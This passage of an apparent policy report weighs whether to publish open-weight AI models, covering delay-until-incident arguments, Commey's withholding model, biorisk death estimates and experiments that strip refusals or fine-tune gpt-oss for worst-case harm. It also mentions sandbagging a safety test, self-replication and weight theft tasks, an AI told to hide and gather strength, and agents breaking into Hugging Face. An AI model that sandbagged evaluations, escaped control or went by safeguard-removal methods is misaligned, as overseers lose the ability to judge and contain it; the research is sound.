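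### Waiting for the first incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights can last in the long run but opposes spending effort on banning them now. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, as it did after the September 11 attacks and the arrival of COVID. Campaigners who demand sacrifices in advance use up their goodwill and usually lose, so in his view they should save early action for threats where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

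Alexander thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a threat, because a clever adversary hides its intentions until it is ready to win. He doesn't think the same of crime with open-weight models. Criminals will use the models for hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, and then governments will panic and ban them. Or perhaps defenders will cope by using AI of their own, and no ban will be needed.

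Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but he expects warning signs there too. Among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, the median death toll is zero, and many classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale to mass killing. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that anthrax letters, for example, would kill two people instead of one. Alexander thinks governments would act at that point, long before anyone was wiping out towns. He concedes that accepting such deaths sounds callous, but he thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to be right, because people who own their models don't have to depend on a few companies.

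A ban after the first incident doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. This weakens Alexander's argument less than it might seem to, because the models available when the two people die are, by assumption, only good enough for a small attack. The danger comes from better models that developers publish before the ban takes effect, and from later improvements to any of the downloaded copies.

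In the margin example, a ban would have to take effect before published models scored above 81.8. If governments needed six months to agree on a ban and enforce it, the warning would have to come by the time published models scored about 70, roughly fifteen months before measured scores reached 100. An incident at 75 would therefore come too late, even though it would look like an early warning.

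Alexander worries less than Nesov about owners improving their models. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he imagined in 2016 that anyone with a leaked algorithm could run a leading laboratory. Today, he writes, people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it. That is roughly true of training the next leading model, which takes enormous computing power, but if a thousand examples can teach an old model to reason, people can still improve the weights they already have.

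Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his own argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. If attempts arrive at random, we can calculate the chance that none occurs in that interval, again with invented rates.

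| Time for effectiveness to double | One attempt every two years | Two attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 1% |
| 1 month | 69% | 22% |

Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world from the table's middle column towards the right-hand one. This shift would help a great deal if progress is slow, but less if it is fast. The table also makes waiting look better than it is, because an attempt near the end of the interval leaves no time for a response. Investigators would also have to notice that AI played a part, which is harder when the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

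Alexander's other answer is that hacking alone will alarm governments in time. It may, but a disaster at a closed laboratory might lead governments to write new rules for closed laboratories, and might even strengthen the case for publishing weights. Antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a closed laboratory while it tests a new model, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also thinks that leaks from such laboratories are a greater risk than open releases. Microsoft's open letter, which 235 companies had signed by the count in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, warns that relying solely on closed models isn't inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

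Alexander's argument holds up fairly well for attacks on software. These happen every day, so early attacks would give plenty of warning, and defenders can repair flaws even while old copies of a model remain in circulation. In biology there may be no warning, and a defence can take years. His exception for takeover may also apply to more cases than he intends. Herd worried that an owner would order an obedient AI to hide and build up its strength, which would give no more warning than if the AI had thought of the plan itself. Alexander relies here on the closed models' lead of about six months, which he expects to give people time to prepare.

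### When withholding is hard to undo

The same economics can favour delaying restrictions on something harmful. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting now, but that the cost of preventing it can also be permanent, which favours waiting. A factory that has replaced its machines to cut pollution can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

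In Pindyck's example, a government can spend $2 billion to stop some pollution today, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton of accumulated pollution now does $20 of harm a year, which in ten years will become either $10 or $30 with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation gives acting now a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Waiting is worth $0.087 billion more than that, because the government can avoid spending the money if the harm falls to $10, when stopping the pollution would not be worthwhile.

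Small changes can reverse the answer. If the pollution clears half as quickly, acting now is better than waiting by $0.162 billion. If the future harm is instead either $0 or $40 a ton, waiting is better by $0.506 billion, and still by $0.341 billion when the pollution clears slowly. This wider range favours delay despite its worse worst case because the average harm is unchanged and the best case is better, so a government that had already acted would regret it more if the harm turned out to be $0.

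For open weights, the equivalent of the $2 billion is whatever a restriction permanently destroys. Companies that build on open models might close and their engineers might move elsewhere. The few laboratories left with the best models might gain enough customers and political influence to stop any later government from letting rivals back in. Great uncertainty about how dangerous the models are would then be a reason to delay restricting them, just as it is a reason to delay publishing them.

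In the release example, suppose that withholding the model for even one period does lasting harm worth H in total, whether or not the model is dangerous. The limit on p becomes (1 + H)/91. If H is zero, this is the original 1.1%. If the harm is half a unit in each of the nine remaining periods, the limit is 6%. At one unit per period, it is 11%, slightly higher than if both publishing and withholding were fully reversible.

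Nobody has measured H for open weights. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. This suggests that irreversibility doesn't always favour caution, though pollution usually builds up gradually, whereas a single engineered pathogen might cause harm suddenly.

H probably also depends on who is withholding. A developer that delays one model by six months can still publish it afterwards, and its rivals will have kept open-weight development going in the meantime. A law that stops all open releases for years could do much more lasting damage. Pindyck also considers a policy whose cost the government can partly recover by reversing it. A restriction on open weights that lapses unless legislators renew it would be closer to such a policy, if the companies it affects survive until it lapses.

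## What withholding costs and whom it delays

The last worked example treated the lasting harm from withholding a model as a single number. Many security professionals think much of that harm falls on the people who protect computer systems. While developers withhold a capable model, hospitals, banks and volunteer software projects can't use it, and the attackers they fear most may already have one as good.

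### The defenders' complaint

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, makes this case in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), after giving the best argument for restriction. A capable model lets anyone use expertise that takes years to acquire. Elite state hackers already have that expertise, but restrictions can delay its spread to everyone else.

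Baloo thinks this argument fails in practice because attack and defence need the same skills. A defender who doesn't understand how an attack would work can't judge how serious a flaw is or plan the repair. Defenders are also short of time, staff and money, and unlike attackers they have to wait for purchasing approval. She cites the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

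According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia says defenders need to run and adapt advanced models on their own machines, especially in an emergency. Hugging Face's investigators did this after hosted models refused to help them.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers. There are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their own software before anyone attacks it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by older methods, so they have less reason to change. AI has been able to help with scams for a few years but has not transformed how attackers work.

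Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where providers watch for abuse. But this supports wide hosted access more than it supports publishing weights. If attackers stay away from hosted models, defenders can have the best tools largely to themselves, and publishing the weights would end that advantage. Saxe does want American developers to publish stronger models, but mainly because democracies might otherwise run most of their AI on models under China's indirect control.

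After the industry's open letter, Anthropic explained that Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and that he wants pre-release testing to settle the question. Testing can settle only part of it, because a developer can find out before release what a model would do for an attacker, but not how soon a hospital will install the security fixes that the model makes possible.

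### Commey's model

Most of this dispute rests on experience and analogy. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns it into mathematics. A laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- Controlled access. The laboratory hosts the model or limits it to approved users.
- A defender-first window. Selected defenders get the model immediately, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a time τ.
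- Safeguarded open weights. The laboratory publishes immediately, with default safeguards.
- Minimally restricted open weights. The laboratory publishes immediately with almost no safeguards, which is the closest of the four to releasing a fully obedient model.

If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies and organised criminals look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Defenders also look for a substitute but have fewer ways to get one. Most opportunistic attackers act only when access is easy.

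Substitutes arrive at random, at a constant yearly rate of λS for sophisticated attackers and λD for defenders, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative starting case, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders. The rates of independent sources add up, so one easy source, such as a comparable foreign release, can greatly shorten a group's wait.

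The harm in each period depends on how far attackers' capability exceeds defenders', and large gaps do disproportionate damage. Opportunistic misuse adds to this harm. Open release brings in more defenders, who know different software, languages and local systems. Commey adds up the benefits minus the harms over time, discounting the future at a rate ρ (0.35 a year in the starting case). Commey then subtracts a one-time loss, I, because nobody can recall published copies. This loss covers only the lasting damage that the yearly figures miss.

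### Who waits longer

If the laboratory keeps the model under controlled access, a group's discounted time with a substitute is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which always increases with λ. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers more discounted access time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. In the starting case, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, a difference of only about two months. Withholding can still be the better policy because it delays both groups, and a year of delay for attackers may matter more than a year of delay for defenders.

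By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release makes access certain, so it adds q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. If q is 1 for everyone, then after one year release adds 0.39 to the sophisticated attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'.

Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and their gain from release is close to the maximum of 1. That is more than either of the other groups gains. The complaint that withholding hurts defenders more than state hackers can be correct even if releasing the model would help these amateur attackers most.

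Commey also gives cases where sophisticated attackers gain more than defenders. If the attackers find substitutes at rate λS = 0.2 and defenders at rate λD = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers after a year, because the defenders would probably have found a substitute by then without the release. If attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but the model is five times as useful to attackers, release still adds slightly more to the attackers (0.68 against 0.61).

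Nobody has measured λS or λD, and they probably vary by task. One model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion. Baloo and Saxe may well be right that determined attackers find substitutes sooner, but neither says how much sooner.

An organization that can download a model may still be unable to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3, which a small hospital is unlikely to have. Commey tested a version of the starting case in which everyone receives the weights on the same day but takes time to put them to use. In that version, immediate safeguarded release beat giving defenders access first only if defenders put the model to use faster than sophisticated attackers. The poorly funded defenders in Baloo's argument are probably among the slowest to do so.

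The complaint is most convincing when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because withholding then hurts defenders without weakening that state. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the harm to defenders.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window provides a head start only if the selected defenders deploy protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at a rate μ, the probability of success is:

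μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the attackers in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5, so deployment takes two years on average. λS is 4, so attackers need about three months, and the window τ lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989, so their product is about 11%. A longer window would barely raise this figure, because attackers have usually succeeded by the end of the first year.

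| Average time to deploy | Average time to find a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |

The top row is Commey's example and the bottom row uses the values from the starting case. The middle row is invented.

Anthropic has tried something close to a defender-first window, though with a hosted model. In April 2026 it gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before others built similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May 22, and some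 asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of 629 fixes, about 12%. This percentage doesn't translate directly into a value for μ, because some reports were only days old and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. On the other hand, a fix doesn't protect people until they install it.

Some defenders were much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Volunteer projects have to check reports from outsiders and then find time for the repairs. Lack of access to a better model may not be their main obstacle, which weakens the claim that withholding weights is what holds defenders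 back.

### Which policy does best

In the starting case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the best result, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted release last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

The starting values are only illustrative, so Commey also varied thirteen of them at once, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

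Each percentage is the share of the chosen space in which a policy wins. It isn't the probability that the policy is right, because nobody knows whether the real world is as likely to be in one part of that space as another. The share for controlled access falls to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rises to 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%.

The share for controlled access also depends heavily on certain inputs. The table gives the share for the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

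| Input | Share in the lowest quarter | Share in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| How fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| One-time losses from a controlled system, such as a breach | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Misuse by amateurs and the ordinary benefits of openness therefore matter more here than how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, although public debate about delay is mostly about that question.

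The ranges for the one-time loss I limit how far the results apply to dangerous models. In the starting case, I is 0.38 for safeguarded release. If it were about three times as large, controlled access would be the best policy. Even the widest range stops at 0.90, so none of the 2,048-point tests includes a loss that large. The loss from a model that let one owner cause mass harm could easily exceed that level. Commey acknowledges that the value of avoiding a catastrophe is an input to the mathematical model, so someone who expects a large irreversible loss can accept all the mathematics and still favour withholding.

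The companies that decide whether to release a model may also favor a different policy than society as a whole would. A laboratory that withholds a model keeps its subscribers and their usage data, whether or not the delay protects anyone. A laboratory that releases the weights may weaken a competitor or set an industry standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. A company's choice is therefore weak evidence about which policy is safer.

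### Safeguards that owners can remove

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will strip the default safeguards from any open-weight model. Safeguards can still be worth including because they deter some of the opportunists. They also get in the way of defenders and other legitimate users. In a simplified version of the model, releasing with safeguards is better than releasing without them when:

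δm + ρ(I₀ − I₁) > βfd + (b₀ − b₁)

On the left, m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. I₀ is the irreversible loss without safeguards, and I₁ is the irreversible loss with them. On the right, d is the defenders' capability, f is the fraction of it lost to unnecessary refusals, and β converts that loss into harm. The final term is any other benefit users give up.

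With Commey's starting values, safeguards prevent about 0.38 a year in losses from misuse. If β is 1, they cause losses of about 0.20 for defenders and 0.06 for other users. Safeguards would remain worthwhile as long as they deterred at least a third of opportunistic misuse.

For a fully obedient model, this result means that even weak safeguards may be better than none, so the fact that experts will remove them isn't enough to justify leaving them out. But the result depends on δ staying constant. Once one skilled owner posts a copy with the safeguards removed, amateurs can download it. Defenders can use it too, so the unnecessary refusals also stop mattering. The safeguards therefore make much difference only until a convenient stripped copy appears.

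### One model or a series

Commey's model applies to a single finished AI system. It doesn't cover when a developer should stop publishing as its systems get stronger. It also leaves out the possibility that owners will later get more capability from the same weights, or that a developer will learn something by waiting.

A developer can analyse a series by repeating the comparison for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile state always has a substitute and that publishing each new model brings a net benefit of 0.4 a year. At Commey's discount rate, this justifies an irreversible loss of up to 0.4/0.35, or about 1.14. If the loss is 0.1 for the first model and doubles with each new one, it reaches 0.8 for the fourth and 1.6 for the fifth, so the developer should publish four models and withhold the fifth. If better training methods later double the danger of the models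 already published, the loss from the fourth rises to 1.6, and the developer should have stopped after three.

Each release also affects the decision about the next one. Attackers who have the fourth model can use it as a starting point or a partial substitute for the fifth, which makes withholding the fifth look less useful. Commey's model omits this effect because it treats the rates at which people find substitutes as given. A laboratory could follow Commey's model at every step and still help create the conditions that seem to justify its next release.

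### A hundred thousand deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said that it couldn't rule out this ability in its hosted model Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded hosted models had the same ability. In most years nobody would die, but in a rare bad year a pandemic might kill millions.

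Greenblatt used COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as the example, and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 expected deaths a year requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or a typical pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says the worst outcomes account for much of the risk, which can reconcile the figures, but the estimate is accurate to within a factor of three at best.

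Other estimates give a larger rise in risk but fewer deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of attack planning. Another version, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities.

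| Estimate | Rise in yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Implied deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, if the typical case is like COVID-19 | 0.33 points | 100,000 | 30 million |
| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities* | 0.5 points | 10,000 | 2 million |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities*, other version | 0.85 points | 12,000 | 1.4 million |

The estimates concern different events, and only Greenblatt's is specifically about open weights. Most of the tenfold gap in expected deaths comes from different assumptions about how deadly an epidemic would be. The expert survey's estimate would match Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic killed about 8 million people.

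Vasco Grilo, commenting on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, compared the estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year with the historical record. Based on deaths since 1900, epidemics and pandemics would be expected to kill about 2.4 million people a year in today's population, so the estimate would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo didn't know whether that was too high or too low.

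### Why Greenblatt would accept the cost

Greenblatt thinks these releases would do more harm than good if only their ordinary benefits are counted. The expected deaths amount to between $100 billion and $1 trillion in damage a year, and Greenblatt doubts open weights would add enough to the economy to offset that.

The risk that much more powerful AI will take over, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30%, changes the answer. Researchers outside the large companies can work on making AI safe by retraining open-weight models, studying them without refusals and examining their internals. Capable open models may also make the public more aware of what is coming. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably save more lives in the long run than the releases would take.

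The improvement needed is very small if one accepts Greenblatt's other numbers. Greenblatt puts expected fatalities from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of more than 1%.

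Nobody could detect an effect of one part in 16,000, and it could just as well go in the wrong direction. Greenblatt concedes that open models may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which is probably bad. One reader pointed out that a country such as North Korea might be able to retrain a leading model even if it couldn't build one. The conclusion therefore depends less on the size of the benefit than on whether open release reduces takeover risk at all.

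Another reader disputed the research benefit, arguing that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The reader concluded that developers could keep most of the benefit by publishing good small models with dangerous biology filtered out of their training data. Someone who replied agreed that further large releases might not matter much, but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. If the objection is right, it supports an earlier stopping point for the largest models but not for small ones.

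Others disputed the death toll. One reader said that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive plan, even when it requires no biology. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities. Someone else thought 0.1% was too low. A reader from outside the field found it suspicious that leading AI companies and employees with large shareholdings had concluded that open models were deadly, and compared the warnings to past attempts to restrict encryption.

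Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, because the death toll would be large and the benefit is uncertain. The case for them also weakens if companies give outside researchers better access to hosted models, or if companies and governments become much more competent at handling later risks. In the meantime, Greenblatt wants developers to remove virology from the training data, which might cut the danger to a half or a third. Stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could eliminate most of the danger at this level of capability.

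Two months later, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation but still thought releasing the model was good overall. The estimate is far below 100,000 partly because Greenblatt saw only about a 25% chance that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of biological danger. The estimate would also have been higher if no other company had been releasing such models.

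Readers thought even this might be too high. One called the model weak and said it had been trained to do well on benchmarks. Another, with laboratory experience, said written tests miss skills such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. That reader thought nobody would know how dangerous these models were until the results came in from a study in which novices did real laboratory work with AI help.

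### Higher stopping points

Greenblatt would stop publishing weights at a higher level of capability. One threshold is when a model can significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, when a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Greenblatt is less sure about models that speed up research on new biological weapons, but thinks they would probably be too dangerous as well.

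Some people want to oppose releases before these points to set a precedent. Greenblatt thinks this would mean a large political fight over a demand that its supporters don't fully believe in, for a doubtful gain. Large companies and governments may not want to publish such powerful models anyway. Nathan Lambert makes a related complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, recalling that people raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. A reader of Greenblatt's post replied that some people should object in advance so that others will listen to them if something goes wrong.

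Avoiding a fight over precedent doesn't require releasing models right up to the limit. Greenblatt admits that developers may underestimate what their models can do. One reader feared that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly in a company's tests, be released as a result and then spread by itself. A developer who accepted Greenblatt's stopping points would still need a safety margin below them.

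Open models have moved closer to autonomous operation since Greenblatt wrote. In 2025, *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks involved in replication, including obtaining resources, stealing the model's own weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. It found no credible threat, but the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, since they are already public.

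In July 2026, the British and American government AI institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out computer attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a long simulated attack on a network, it reached step 17 on average. The best open-weight model a month earlier had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without further help once somebody had told it to and given it initial access. That is some way short of surviving independently on the internet, but a model could break into computers to find somewhere to run.

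Neither test measured how much a model speeds up AI research. If open-weight models lag in research skills by about the four to seven months that UK AISI found for computer attacks, one could reach Greenblatt's 1.5-times point about half a year after the first closed model.

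## Experiments on what released weights can be made to do

The argument for stopping early assumes that a skilled owner can make a model with default safeguards almost fully obedient. Several teams have tested this by removing the refusals from published models and measuring what remained. Others have trained models to be as dangerous as possible, or tried to build models without dangerous knowledge.

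### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models with and without their safeguards, and called the difference in dangerous ability the safety gap. The direct way to measure it would be to ask for real help with weapons and have experts grade the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two simpler measurements:

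effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on harmless biology that is closely related to weapons work. Compliance is the share of questions the model answers from a set of 283 openly dangerous ones about biological weapons. A model that refuses them all scores zero on compliance, even if it is knowledgeable.

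Researchers tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the versions without safeguards answered up to 95%.

These figures show why the gap grows with size. If every model answered 5% of the dangerous questions, the smallest would score about 0.03 and the largest about 0.04. If every model answered 95%, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Someone who tested only the released versions could conclude that larger models are no more dangerous than smaller ones. The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the only other family in the study.

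The measure is rough. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the exam questions right, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. Models may also do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones from the same field, in which case the product overstates the danger.

Removing safeguards sometimes damages a model. One approach lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another left the quality almost unchanged, so owners can make a model obedient without losing much ability.

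Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, describes removing safeguards from several capable open-weight models as "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, asked more than 130 models for help of the kind a terrorist might want. As released, open-weight and hosted models did about equally well at refusing. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety, but a version with its safeguards removed scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

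Removing a small model's safeguards can take minutes and cost nothing, and most people who want an obedient model can download one that someone else has already altered. In September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Default safeguards may still deter casual misuse, but only by people who don't look for these copies.

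### Models that comply as shipped

For some tasks, people who have a model's weights don't need to remove its refusals, because it doesn't refuse. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

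CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, got more mixed results when it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it never refused in 10 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

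According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's safeguards respond mainly to openly malicious wording. An attacker who wants an exploit can leave out its purpose. Security engineers make the same requests to test their own systems, so Z.ai may have had good reasons to allow them. On such requests, though, GLM-5.2 already behaves much like a fully obedient model.

Grades for whole companies can hide this. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) graded developers on how well their models refuse direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm. A model fails if it walks the user through the task, even with a warning. Z.ai received an A+, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta received a C+, DeepSeek a C and Mistral an F+. These grades show that Mistral's and DeepSeek's models often obey even when the harm is obvious. Because the requests were direct, Z.ai's A+ shows little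 about what its models will do when someone describes a dangerous task in neutral terms.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI also wanted to know how much more a hostile owner could teach it. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

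The researchers first produced a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and practice at searching the web, and in hacking, using 264 exercises from security competitions. In these competitions, contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text.

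*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the results with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own.

| Biology test | Subject | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
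| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments with unpublished instructions | Worse | Clearly better |

The released model and the owner's retrained version differed most on the Gryphon test. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained one beat the experts, who scored about 20%. The retrained model had more trouble with laboratory instructions. Even after training aimed at this weakness, it fell short of the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA.

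The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Retraining improved hacking ability much less. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. OpenAI also built five simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. Every model failed on all of them unless it received hints.

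Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and improving web access. The researchers think the hacking result was weak partly because neither change helped there. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and web searches led to useful information only 4% of the time. The model usually failed because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, which are general weaknesses that OpenAI had already tried to fix in its ordinary training.

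The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had two reasons to think the release was safe enough. The first was that it judged the retrained gpt-oss to be below its "High" danger level. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat. It had placed o3 below that level, and the retrained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject.

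The second reason was that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't retrained those other models, so it probably underestimated what they could be made to do. If so, gpt-oss added even less risk than the comparison suggests.

Both reasons depended on how capable other models were in August 2025. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model released in July, as High in biology, so the dangerous range was not far above o3. Each new open-weight release also makes the marginal comparison easier to pass.

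By mid-2026 the comparison had changed considerably. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The test differed from the one gpt-oss had failed, but it was no easier than the simplest of OpenAI's five networks.

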